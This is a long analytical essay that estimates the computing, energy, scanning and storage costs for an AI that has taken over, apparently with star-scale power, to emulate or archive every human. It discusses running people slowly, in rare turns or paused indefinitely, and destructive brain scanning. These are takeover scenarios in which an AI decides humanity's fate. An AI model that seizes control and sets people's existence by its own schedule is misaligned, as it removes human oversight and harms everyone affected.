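Lacki estimates that stars brighter than the Sun, a small minority, emit about 97% of the galaxy's light. An AI could get most of the galaxy's power by visiting relatively few stars, but it would need much larger swarms there. A swarm around a star 800 times as bright as the Sun needs 800 times the collector area to stay at the same temperature.

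These stars could not work together as one fast computer. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so getting an answer takes about eight and a half years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an exchange between its edges would take roughly 200,000 years. The AI could still give each star an independent part of a task, such as checking different cases of a mathematical problem, and collect the results much later. This arrangement would suit emulated people well enough, since a whole society could run around one star, but someone who wrote to a friend at the next star would wait more than eight years for a reply.

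## The total for everyone alive and its share of the supply

In the central case, where one brain takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, running every living person continuously in real time would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP/s. An AI that surrounded the Sun with hardware no better than the H100 would have about 4 × 10^37 FLOP/s. Counting only arithmetic, that is enough to run the whole human population about eight billion times over.

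The number of people is the best-known input. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives 8.3 billion, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for July 2026, a difference of about 1%. Estimates of the computing needed per brain differ by ten orders of magnitude. The table multiplies each one by 8.3 billion and compares the total with the two supply figures for the Sun, one for hardware like the H100 and one for hardware at the Landauer limit. (The totals and shares in this section are new calculations unless the text names a source.)

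| What runs | FLOP/s per person | FLOP/s for everyone | Share of 4 × 10^37 | Share of 10^44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled copy | 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^-13 | 8 × 10^-20 |
| Event-driven emulation, pessimistic case | 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^-10 | 8 × 10^-17 |
| Brute-force emulation, 2025 scenario | 1.4 × 10^19 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^-9 | 10^-15 |
| Level 5, finely divided neurons | 10^22 | 8 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-13 |
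| Level 6, with chemistry | 10^25 | 8 × 10^34 | 0.2% | 8 × 10^-10 |

The shares range from about 10^-19 to 0.2%. Even in the last row, with 2022 chips, emulating a year of life for everyone would use no more energy than the Sun gives off in a day. In the second row, it would use as much as the Sun gives off in about 7 milliseconds.

### The same total in watts

FLOP/s leave out memory, so a calculation in watts has to start from the number of chips. The central case's 20,000 H100-equivalents per person come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong. The estimate is rough, and the memo's author says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculation. At 700 watts per chip:

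one person: 20,000 × 700 = 14 million watts
everyone: 14 million × 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 watts

Running everyone would take nearly 6,000 times humanity's total energy use, which Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts at about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. That comes to 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and the emulations would need two thirds of it. If the computers were on the ground and ran on nuclear power, they would roughly double the heat the planet has to get rid of.

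The same power is 3 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's total output. At 10 kilograms per chip, all the hardware would weigh about as much as a rocky asteroid 12 kilometres across.

The page on If Anyone Builds It puts a living body's power use at about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. Emulating them on H100s would take 140,000 times as much power. So Greenblatt's view that keeping people as uploads takes the fewest resources can be right only if the hardware is much better or the uploads hardly ever run.

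The 100 watts covers only the energy in food, though, and crops capture a small part of the sunlight that falls on them. An AI that left the Earth as it is would have to forgo all 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach it, about one and a half times the power needed to run everyone on H100s. More efficient chips would widen the gap. At the Landauer limit, with a thousand bit erasures per operation, the arithmetic for one person would take about 2 watts, a tenth of what a living brain uses.

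The figure of 14 million watts could be too high, because it assumes that every chip runs at full power. Chips running a person in real time would be idle much of the time. Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of the person's life, and the chips take about 11 microseconds to update the neurons for one step. The memo estimates that the same 20,000 chips could run a person at up to about five times real time, which allows 20 microseconds per step and leaves some time for sending signals. At ten times real time, the chips would have only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short to finish the arithmetic.

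### Testing the result

Simulating bodies and surroundings adds little to the total in the central case. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed more for them than the 10^13 FLOP/s per person estimated for a shared city. They scaled up a simulation of 30 arm muscles to the body's 600 or so and got about 10^14 FLOP/s. They allowed several hundred trillion FLOP/s more for convincing input to all the senses, mostly for realistic lighting. Together these come to perhaps 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than 0.1% of the brain's computation in the central case but would increase a distilled copy's by half.

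Counting both memory and arithmetic raises the central case from 9,000 H100s per person to 20,000. The effect could be much larger for distilled copies. If a copy running at 10^15 FLOP/s still had to store the full 3.5 petabytes of an unpruned emulation, it would need about 44,000 H100s, and the share of the supply needed to run everyone would rise about three-thousandfold, to 7 parts in 10 billion. For the most detailed models, memory matters less than arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom put the memory for level 5 at about 10 petabytes, which would fit on 125,000 H100s, while the arithmetic would need about 150 million.

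An AI might also want to run the dead. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, by the Population Reference Bureau, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, 14 times the number now alive. The estimate is partly guesswork, since no population data exist for more than 99% of human history, and a *Scientific American* article with the same title says it seems far too small. Most of these people left nothing from which anyone could rebuild their brains, but the Sun produces more than enough power to run them. Even if the true number were ten times higher, running them all would take about 4 parts in 100 million of the Sun's output.

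Copying each person can raise the total without limit. A thousand copies of everyone would take 3 parts in 10 million of the Sun's output. To use 1% of that output, the AI would have to run about 33 million copies of each living person.

The next table shows the H100 calculation in watts with each pessimistic change applied separately, then with all of them together. The figure for slow chips uses the 1.1% of peak speed that CerebroSim sustained. At that speed, one person would need about 800,000 H100s.

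| Change | Multiplies the total by | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| Detailed substitutes for other people | 2 | 6 × 10^-10 |
| Solar panels that are 20% efficient | 5 | 1.5 × 10^-9 |
| Everyone ever born | 14 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Chips that run at 1.1% of peak speed | 40 | 10^-8 |
| A thousand copies of each person | 1,000 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| All of these together | about 6 million | 0.2% |

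### What would have to be wrong

Suppose the power needed to run everyone starts to matter at 1% of the Sun's output. This threshold is arbitrary, and an AI might refuse to devote even a small fraction of that to people, but it shows how far off the estimates could be before the power needed would matter.

The level of detail is one source of error that could be large enough to matter. With hardware like the H100, running everyone would take 1% of the supply if each brain needed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s. That is 80 million times the central figure but only five times the figure for level 6. Level 7, which tracks proteins, would take 2% of the supply, and level 8, which tracks the states of groups of proteins, would take about 20%. Level 9, which also tracks where those groups are in the cell, would take the output of more than 200 Suns.

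With chips at the Landauer limit, level 9 would take less than 0.01% of the Sun's output. But level 10, which follows every molecule, would still need about 800 million Suns, or roughly 1% of the Milky Way's light. So if emulating a person requires following individual molecules, no single star could power emulations of everyone alive.

With 20% efficient solar panels and H100s running at 1.1% of their peak speed, even running everyone at level 6 would take roughly the whole supply. This assumes that emulation needs the most demanding level that most participants in the 2007 workshop expected, and that an AI able to surround a star can't improve a 2022 chip or the software running on it. That combination seems unlikely.

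The other assumption is that the AI has a star's worth of power. In the central case with H100s, emulating everyone takes more than 1% of the supply if the supply is below about 1.2 × 10^19 watts. Even around a brown dwarf of 10^21 watts, the dimmest that Scharf and Witkowski consider, humanity would take only 0.01% of the output. But 1.2 × 10^19 watts is about 70 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI still confined to this planet would have far less power than that. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because the AI would start on Earth.

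### Brain-equivalents are not people

Published counts of how many minds a star could support can look much higher. Sharma's scale, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by energy use, multiplies power by the efficiency of computers and divides by an estimate of the brain's own processing rate. For the whole Sun:

3.8 × 10^26 watts × 10^12 operations per joule = 3.8 × 10^38 FLOP/s
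3.8 × 10^38 ÷ 10^16 FLOP/s per brain = 3.8 × 10^22 brain-equivalents

In the central case with H100s, the Sun could power about 2.7 × 10^19 emulated people, 1,400 times fewer than in the estimate that uses Sharma's efficiency figure. That figure accounts for a factor of about ten, because it is for the low-precision arithmetic of AI models, which runs faster than brain simulations can. Another factor of 60 arises because that estimate assumes a brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 6 × 10^17. The remaining factor of just over two comes from the extra chips that an emulation needs for memory.

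Sharma says a brain-equivalent is a rough yardstick and "not a literal claim" about reproducing a human mind. The unit works like horsepower, which compares an engine's power with that of a horse. By Sharma's estimate, the world's AI hardware already supplied around a million brain-equivalents in 2024, though none of it was running an emulated person.

In January 2026, Shiller estimated the number of digital minds, meaning AI systems with several traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence and the ability to learn. They need not resemble any human who ever lived. Shiller first forecast how many such systems people will want as friends, assistants, game characters and so on. The median forecast is 4.8 million in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. A virtual friend that chats for six hours a week counts as one digital mind, as does a simulated world's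 inhabitant that runs day and night.

Shiller's second method divides the available computing power by a benchmark, and the result depends heavily on which benchmark it uses. In the moderate scenario, the world's AI chips reach a combined 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP/s by 2050. If 0.01% of that went to digital minds, it would support:

| Unit | FLOP/s each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, a small language model, at 100 words or word fragments a second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 billion |
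| Shiller's human-brain benchmark | 10^15 | 3.3 million |
| Sharma's brain-equivalent | 10^16 | 330,000 |
| Emulated person, central case | 6 × 10^17 | 5,400 |

The last number is too high because Shiller's totals use peak speeds that brain simulations can't reach, and because the calculation leaves out memory. Even with these favorable assumptions, all the AI chips in the moderate scenario for 2050 could run at most 54 million emulated people in real time, less than 1% of the people now alive.

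## Running people slowly, in turns or with long pauses

The figure of 54 million people assumes that each of them runs continuously in real time. An AI short of hardware could still run everyone if it ran them slowly or only some of the time. The average computation for one person is:

average FLOP/s = b × speed × duty cycle

Here b is the computing power that one brain needs in real time, and speed is relative to real time. The *duty cycle* is the fraction of time for which the emulation is running. Someone who runs at half speed for half the time needs a quarter of the average computation. (The calculations in this section are new unless the text names a source.)

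An emulated person wouldn't notice a pause, because the first moment after it would seem to follow directly from the last moment before it. They also wouldn't notice being run slowly if their simulated surroundings slowed down too. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) makes the same point about whole civilizations, which don't experience a slowdown if their sense of time keeps pace with their computers.

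In the central case, 80 years of one person's experience takes about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, whether the computer spends 80 years on them or 80 million. Running that much experience for everyone alive on H100s would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 0.8 seconds. Spreading lives out over a longer time lets the AI use less hardware at any one time.

### What each method saves

Running a person slowly reduces the arithmetic per second and the energy it uses, but the whole brain state has to stay in working memory. Someone running at a hundredth of real time would still need 20,000 H100s to hold that state, although about 90 could do the arithmetic.

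Taking turns frees the memory too. When a turn ends, the AI copies the brain state to storage and gives the chips to someone else. A full pause leaves only the cost of storage. The first three schedules below all give a person the same amount of experience per year:

| Schedule | Average FLOP/s | H100s occupied, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always running, at 1/100 of real time | 6 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
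| Real time, one day in 100 | 6 × 10^15 | 200 |
| Five times real time, one day in 500 | 6 × 10^15 | 40 |
| Paused | 0 | 0 |

Running an emulation very slowly can reduce the fast memory it needs. In real time, signals reach synapses about 170 trillion times a second, so the synapse data has to be in fast memory. At a ten-thousandth of real time, only 17 billion signals arrive each second. Reading and rewriting 32 bytes for each signal comes to about a terabyte a second, so the AI could keep the synapse data in ordinary storage if the storage could handle that many small, scattered requests. The neurons' own state changes at every step and would still need fast memory. At 80 bytes per neuron, that is about 7 terabytes, which fits on roughly 90 H100s.

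Slowing an emulation down further saves almost nothing once memory makes up most of its cost. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that halving an emulation's speed halves the cost of computing but leaves the cost of memory the same. The economist Robin Hanson used Grace's figures to estimate the slowest worthwhile speed. His middle estimate was 10^-10 (a ten-billionth) of human speed, in a range from 10^-14 to 10^-6. At the middle speed, someone who had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year.

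### The time it takes to change places

Moving brains in and out of memory takes time. With the learning variables at full precision, an unpruned emulation takes roughly 4 petabytes. If the AI can load it at a terabyte a second:

4,000 terabytes ÷ 1 terabyte per second = 4,000 seconds ≈ 67 minutes

Saving the changed brain at the end of a turn takes as long as loading it. If the AI does one transfer after the other, each switch between people occupies the chips for about 2 hours and 13 minutes. With one-hour turns, the chips would spend more than two thirds of their time on transfers. To keep that share to 10%, each turn would have to last about 20 hours.

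A faster connection would allow much shorter turns. Four petabytes fill 50,000 H100s, and if every chip could load its 80 gigabytes at a gigabyte a second, the whole brain would load in 80 seconds. Turns of 24 minutes would then keep the loss to 10%.

Now suppose that existing hardware could run 2,000 people at once, which is roughly what the world's AI chips could manage at the end of 2026. If everyone gets an equal share, each person's share per year is:

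2,000 × 31.6 million seconds ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 7.6 seconds

If each person ran for under eight seconds a year, an 80-year life would take 332 million years. Giving everyone a turn each year would also be impractical, because the AI would spend over an hour loading each brain to run it for eight seconds. With 20-hour turns and the slower connection, each person would get one turn about every 10,500 years.

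### How fast an emulation can run

Running emulations faster than real time lets the same chips serve more people. At five times real time, which is about the limit for an emulation on 20,000 H100s, each person's experience would rise to 38 seconds a year.

Hanson thinks emulations could run far faster than brains. *Scales*, a chapter of his book on a society of emulations, compares neurons with electronic circuits. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Signal delays would not necessarily prevent this, since signals travel at least a million times faster in circuit boards than in nerves.

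The two limits differ so much because they assume different hardware. Each of the 20,000 H100s has to update more than four million neurons at every step. Hanson's calculation is for a machine that works on all the neurons in parallel, and he adds that the speed depends on cheap energy and cooling. At an H100's energy per operation, an emulation running a million times faster than real time would draw about 6 trillion watts, nearly a third of all the power humanity uses. The machine would also have to be compact, because it would have to finish each 100-microsecond step of brain activity in a ten-billionth of a second, and light travels only 3 centimetres in that time.

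If an AI could build such machines, it could run an 80-year life in 42 minutes, less time than it takes to load the brain at a terabyte a second. Two thousand machines could give everyone alive a full life in about 1,400 years, and would spend three quarters of that time transferring brain data.

### Why slower running can use less energy

An ordinary chip uses about the same energy per operation at any speed. To turn a 0 into a 1, it connects a small store of charge straight to the full supply voltage, and the rush of current wastes half of CV² as heat, where C is the capacity of the store and V is the voltage. Switching less often doesn't change that amount. *Adiabatic* circuits raise the voltage gradually, so less energy turns into heat along the way, and they return much of the stored charge to the power supply afterwards. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the approximate loss for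 each cycle:

energy lost = (RC ÷ T) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × T

R is the resistance of the charge's path, and T is the time the voltage takes to rise. Doubling T halves the first term but doubles the last, because transistors leak a little current for as long as they are on. If a circuit loses 100 units of energy to resistance and 1 to leakage, running it ten times more slowly changes these to 10 and 10, so the total falls from 101 to 20. Running it a hundred times more slowly changes them to 1 and 100, which brings the total back to 101.

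The circuit also has to be reversible. Thornton points out that when an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), physics sets no minimum on the energy a reversible gate loses, so in principle the savings could be very large.

Working hardware has saved much less. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, and Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that one from the startup Vaire Computing used around 30% less energy than a traditional chip for the same work. In Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial's *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026), simulated adiabatic gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than ordinary ones. That figure excludes the energy needed to generate the gradual rise and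 fall in voltage.

Slow chips do less work each, so an AI would need more of them. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains that the trade is still worthwhile for work that many chips can share. While leakage is small, ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work for about a tenth of the energy. But at some point the extra chips cost more than the energy they save. The total cost is lowest when hardware and energy cost about the same. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) likewise expects emulations on reversible hardware to spend about as much on hardware as on energy. An AI that had just taken over would probably have too few chips to run them slowly. Slow chips would suit it better once it had plenty of matter and wanted to make its energy last.

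### Waiting for a colder universe

A more extreme way to save energy is to wait. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and the faint radiation that fills space, now at 2.7 kelvin, cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will level off near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as today. They call waiting for this *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it could explain why nobody has seen aliens.

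If this is right, the energy that gives one person a second of experience now could later give all 8.3 billion people almost 4 trillion years each. Even an AI that cared only about how much experience people had would therefore leave them paused for a very long time.

Using the energy slowly would also allow more computation, because computers heat themselves as they run. In the 2017 calculation, making a fixed supply of energy last 10,000 times longer increases the total computation tenfold. The most extreme version waits 10^17 years after each erased bit for the heat to escape. At a thousand erasures per floating-point operation, one second of a person's experience would take about 6 × 10^37 years.

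Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that nearly all of this waiting is unnecessary. They argue that erasing bits uses up order, and that one bit of order in the surroundings is enough to erase one bit at any temperature. The universe is full of things besides the background radiation that could absorb the disorder from erasing bits, though the 2017 paper assumes that the disorder has to go into the radiation. For example, an ideal engine running between two bodies at different temperatures could power erasures until the temperatures were equal, without using the background radiation.

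On this account, waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Before then it has a reason to hurry, because matter it doesn't control is constantly losing order. Bennett and colleagues also note that moving parts of a computation forward loses energy, much as friction does, and that this loss falls as the computer slows down. If errors occur at a constant rate, the computer has a most efficient speed, and running below it uses more extra energy to correct errors than it saves on friction.

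The reply seems right about the physics, but it assumes nearly ideal machines. A Dyson swarm that radiates its heat into space adds disorder to the background, and Bennett and colleagues accept that doing this too early gives up some of the later gain. But the loss is probably small for people running on sunlight. The Sun shines whether or not anyone uses the light, and a star gives off only about 0.07% of its mass as energy over its lifetime, by the 2017 paper's figures. Unless the AI could store sunlight on a huge scale or stop the Sun from shining, it would not gain much by keeping people paused until the universe was colder.

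### Staying in contact

*The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulations work for a living and pay for their own speed. Hanson expects a typical worker to run at a thousand times human speed. Speeds would cluster around a few standard values, each about eight times the one below it, because people who think at very different rates find it hard to talk. To someone running a thousand times faster, a one-minute answer from a person at human speed would seem to take almost 17 hours.

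Retired emulations could run slowly, on very little computing power. In his blog post *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares them to ghosts because others could reach them only with some trouble and would usually ignore them. After a takeover, no one in the archive could buy more speed, so the AI would decide who could talk to whom.

Running people more slowly lets them talk across greater distances. Hanson calculates that emulations at a thousand times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, or signals take longer than their reaction times. At human speed the limit is about 15,000 kilometres, and at 1/20,000 of human speed it is 300 million kilometres, the width of a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. People anywhere in such a swarm could then have a normal conversation, though an 80-year life would take 1.6 million years.

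Taking turns has the opposite effect. With 2,000 places, the AI could run a whole village together, but one villager's sister might live in another village and her husband's parents in a third. Any division would separate some families and friends, though they could still write to each other. If a woman left a letter for her sister at the end of a 20-hour turn, the reply would be waiting at the start of her next one, and would seem to have come overnight even if 10,500 years had passed.

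The turns would also have to be equal. If a man ran twice as often as his wife, he would age 40 years while she aged 20.

### How a schedule becomes a permanent pause

An AI can end an intermittent schedule without ever deciding to, simply by continuing to postpone the next turn. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If resources become more valuable the longer someone waits, it is always better to wait, and nobody ever uses them. The cooling universe avoids the paradox because its temperature levels off, so waiting eventually stops helping. But an AI that found a better use for the chips every time a turn came round would keep postponing it indefinitely.

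Long gaps also leave more time for something to go wrong. If the archive had a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year, and each person got 20 hours every 10,500 years, the average person would get about 95 turns, or 79 days of experience, before the archive was destroyed. Very slow running has the same weakness. Grace remarks that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at speeds such as a ten-billionth of human speed, where a thousand years of safety would give a person about three seconds of experience.

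The turns could also shrink. If everyone's first turn lasted 20 hours and each later turn was half as long as the one before, the schedule could continue forever and nobody would be paused for good. But each person's total running time would always stay below 40 hours.

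## The cost of scanning and storing every brain

A permanently paused person needs only storage, but the AI has to make the brain record before it can store it. Known methods would cut the brain into more than a million pieces and photograph them all, which could take about as much energy as running that person on H100s for a year. Keeping the finished record takes far less. (The calculations in this section are new unless the text names a source.)

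### From tissue to wiring diagram

Brain tissue decays soon after death, so the process starts with pumping a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. The fixative links proteins into a firm mesh and stops the brain's chemistry. This kills the cells but leaves their synapses in place.

Electron microscopes show the finest detail. A machine shaves the tissue into sections about 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the microscope scans each section with a beam of electrons. A brain 93 millimetres high would yield about 3 million sections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the fastest microscopes, which have 91 beams, record up to 200 million voxels (points of a three-dimensional image) a second on average. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, one of these microscopes would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain. The images show very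 little chemistry, so two synapses with different receptors can look the same.

*Expansion microscopy* enlarges the tissue so that a cheaper light microscope can image it. Light microscopes can't separate points much closer than 250 nanometres. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, anchor its proteins to the gel and add water, which makes the gel swell evenly in all directions. After 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, so the microscope can separate them. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark four to six proteins at a time, which helps identify each synapse's type.

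A program then traces every neuron through the images. One millimetre of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, can pass through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can attach the axon to the wrong cell. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting such mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a newer program that reportedly made the corrections 84 times faster, and a superintelligence could presumably make all the corrections itself. The tracing might take 10^24 operations per brain, about as many as running the person for 19 days in the central case.

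So far, complete brain maps exist only for small animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. An earlier fruit fly map took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's.

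### The equipment for one brain and for everyone

The best published result with expansion microscopy covered 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope would need 900,000 years to scan it. Another light microscope records voxels 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail to trace neurons. A microscope with both that speed and the finer detail would need 16,000 years, so 16,000 of them could scan a brain in one year.

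The equipment would cost about $1 billion to $2 billion, at $50,000 to $100,000 for each microscope's parts. Preparing 1.2 million blocks of tissue would also take 2 to 3 million hours of work by people or robots. More microscopes would shorten the scan, but the chemicals would still take several weeks to soak in and react.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues project a cost of about $1 by 2030, at which mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion. Microscope parts account for about two cents per neuron, so the estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion per brain depends on making everything else very cheap. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

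Scanning everyone within ten years would take about 13 trillion microscopes, or 1,600 per person. If each weighed 100 kilograms, they would together weigh nearly as much as all the H100s needed to run everyone. If each used 1,000 watts, scanning one brain would take the equivalent of 16 million watts for a year, slightly more than the 14 million watts needed to run the person. Scanning everyone would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a hundredth of a second. Scanning would therefore also be easy for an AI with a star's worth of power, but for an AI confined to the Earth it would be about as hard as running everyone for a year.

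### Why the scan destroys the brain

Electron microscopy requires extremely thin sections, and expansion microscopy turns the tissue into a swollen gel, so neither can scan a living brain. Light can enter a living brain, but it scatters so much that individual cells blur deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Functional MRI reaches the whole brain, but even its smallest voxels are more than a hundred times as wide as a synapse.

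X-rays look more promising because they pass through thick tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (accelerators that produce intense X-rays) that plans to image an entire human brain. The collaboration can already image a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to finish a brain in just over two years. But its 300-nanometre resolution will be too coarse to map individual synapses, and it still has to slice the brain. Other teams have resolved single synapses with X-rays, in tiny specimens set in radiation-resistant resin. The radiation needed for such fine detail can damage even dead tissue, so a living person would presumably not survive it.

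A slow scan of a living brain would also be inconsistent. Some synapses change within minutes, so a scan that took a year would record one part of the brain as it was in January and another as it was in December.

A superintelligence might avoid the problem of depth by sending tiny machines through the blood vessels. The machines would still have to inspect 170 trillion synapses and send petabytes of data out of the head without overheating or tearing the tissue. No known law of physics clearly forbids this, but no known method comes close to achieving it. It is safer to assume that everyone in the archive died before or during the scan.

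### How many bytes a person takes

The size of a brain record depends mostly on whether the AI keeps the images. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, Zanichelli and colleagues put the raw images of one brain at 2 to 2.8 × 10^21 bytes. The wiring takes about a millionth of that. Specifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, and adding the synapse's strength, type and position might bring the total to 100 bits:

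170 trillion synapses × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10^16 bits ≈ 2 petabytes

Allowing another 1,000 bits for the properties of each neuron adds less than 1%. Sharma uses an even lower figure for the brain's memory, about 1 petabyte.

A running emulation takes 3 to 5 petabytes. For someone who has never run as an emulation, the AI could probably store only the wiring and fill in typical values for calcium levels and other quantities that change from moment to moment. People recover from deep anaesthesia, which silences much of the brain's activity, so losing the exact state of that activity probably doesn't erase the person.

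| What the AI keeps | Per person | For everyone, in yottabytes (10^24 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 2 to 2.8 × 10^21 bytes | about 20 million |
| Images compressed 128-fold | about 2 × 10^19 bytes | about 160,000 |
| Full running state | 3 to 5 petabytes | 25 to 42 |
| Wiring only | 2 petabytes | 17 |

Sharma puts the world's data in 2024 at 1.75 to 2.0 × 10^23 bytes. Storing the wiring of everyone alive would take roughly 90 times as much. But figures like Sharma's usually count everything people create or copy in a year, most of which they delete, so storage capacity is a better comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 forecast that the whole world would have about 16 × 10^21 bytes of storage in 2025, enough for the wiring of 8 million people or the uncompressed brain images of six to eight.

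### Compression and what people share

Compression that preserves every bit would not shrink the images much. *Lossless Compression Performance for PETRA III Datasets* (2026) compares nine tools on data from an X-ray research facility and estimates that they could shrink the facility's main storage by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1.

Much larger savings are possible if the AI can discard some detail. In *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to replace each image with a small grid of codes, chosen from a list of 256, and to redraw the image from those codes. Another program detected synapses with 93.9% accuracy after 512-fold compression and 94.1% on the original images. Compressing the images 1,024-fold removed much of the fine texture. An AI might want to keep less-compressed images until it knew which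 details an emulation needs.

In some of the redrawn images, neurons were easier to trace than in the originals because the network had filled in faint or broken membranes. This helps with studying brains in general, but it is a risk in an archive of particular people because the network could also draw a connection that someone never had.

The network can do this because brain tissue looks much the same everywhere. Yang and colleagues trained one version on human cortex and another on mouse cerebellum, then tested each on the other tissue. At 16-fold compression, both scored at least 0.968 on a scale where 1 means a perfect copy, only slightly below their scores on the tissue they were trained on.

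It is much less clear how far common patterns could compress the wiring data. The first wiring diagram of the roundworm combined data from several worms, which was possible because every worm has nearly the same neurons in the same places. Human neurons don't match up one to one between people, so the AI couldn't store a single reference brain and a short list of each person's differences.

General patterns in brain wiring could still shrink the record. If a synapse's target is usually one of the nearest million neurons, specifying the target takes about 20 bits instead of 37, which shrinks the record by about 17%. Other regularities might raise the total saving to half, but that figure is a guess because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, nobody has measured how much wiring varies even between individual mice.

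### Keeping the archive for a long time

Every storage medium decays, so a lasting archive needs spare data. Suppose the AI splits each record into ten pieces and uses a standard error-correcting code to calculate four more. The record then takes up 40% more space, but any ten of the fourteen pieces are enough to rebuild it. If three distant sites each hold all fourteen pieces, the archive grows from 42 yottabytes to about 175.

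Keeping the copies far apart protects them against local disasters. If each of the three sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each year, and the AI always rebuilt a lost site before the next year began, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a billion. This assumes that the sites fail independently, but a software error that spread to every site, or a decision by the AI to delete the copies, could destroy all three at once.

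Ordinary hard drives would be a poor choice for storing the archive. If each drive held 30 terabytes and weighed 0.7 kilograms, the archive would need nearly 6 trillion of them, weighing about 4 billion tonnes in total. Running them continuously at 7 watts each would take twice as much power as humanity uses, but they could stay off almost all the time. If the AI copied everything onto new drives every ten years, the copying would use an average of about 30 billion watts, or 4 watts per person.

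Making the new drives would take much more energy. If manufacturing takes 100 million joules per kilogram, which may be too low for electronics, replacing the drives every ten years would use an average of 1.3 trillion watts. That is about 160 watts per person, more than the 100 watts a living body uses. Running everyone on H100s would take about 100,000 times as much power as replacing the drives.

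A denser, longer-lasting medium would remove most of this burden. If each bit took a million atoms of silicon, the whole archive with its spare copies would weigh about 65,000 tonnes, less than a large aircraft carrier. DNA is denser still, since each letter can hold two bits. A single bare copy of 42 yottabytes would weigh about 90 kilograms, although a usable archive would need many duplicate strands and labels to put them in order. At the Landauer limit, erasing all 175 yottabytes at room temperature would take about 4 million joules, as much as an electric kettle uses in half an hour. No real machine comes close to that limit, but physics doesn't require much energy to maintain an archive.

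The AI would also have to keep instructions for reading the records and a working model of how neurons behave. Most of this is the same for everyone, so it would add very little to the total.

### Keeping the brains themselves

An AI that couldn't yet scan everyone could preserve the brains and scan them later. Glutaraldehyde keeps tissue stable for months, but some molecules, including the fats in cell membranes, slowly drift out of place. For longer storage, technicians can use *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*. After treating the brain with glutaraldehyde, they replace much of its water with antifreeze and cool it to below about −130 °C, where it becomes a glass-like solid and almost all chemical change stops.

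Freezing a brain without a fixative risks more damage. Ice crystals can tear cells apart, and the antifreeze that prevents them has to reach every part of the brain before the tissue decays. Fixing the tissue first gives the antifreeze more time to spread.

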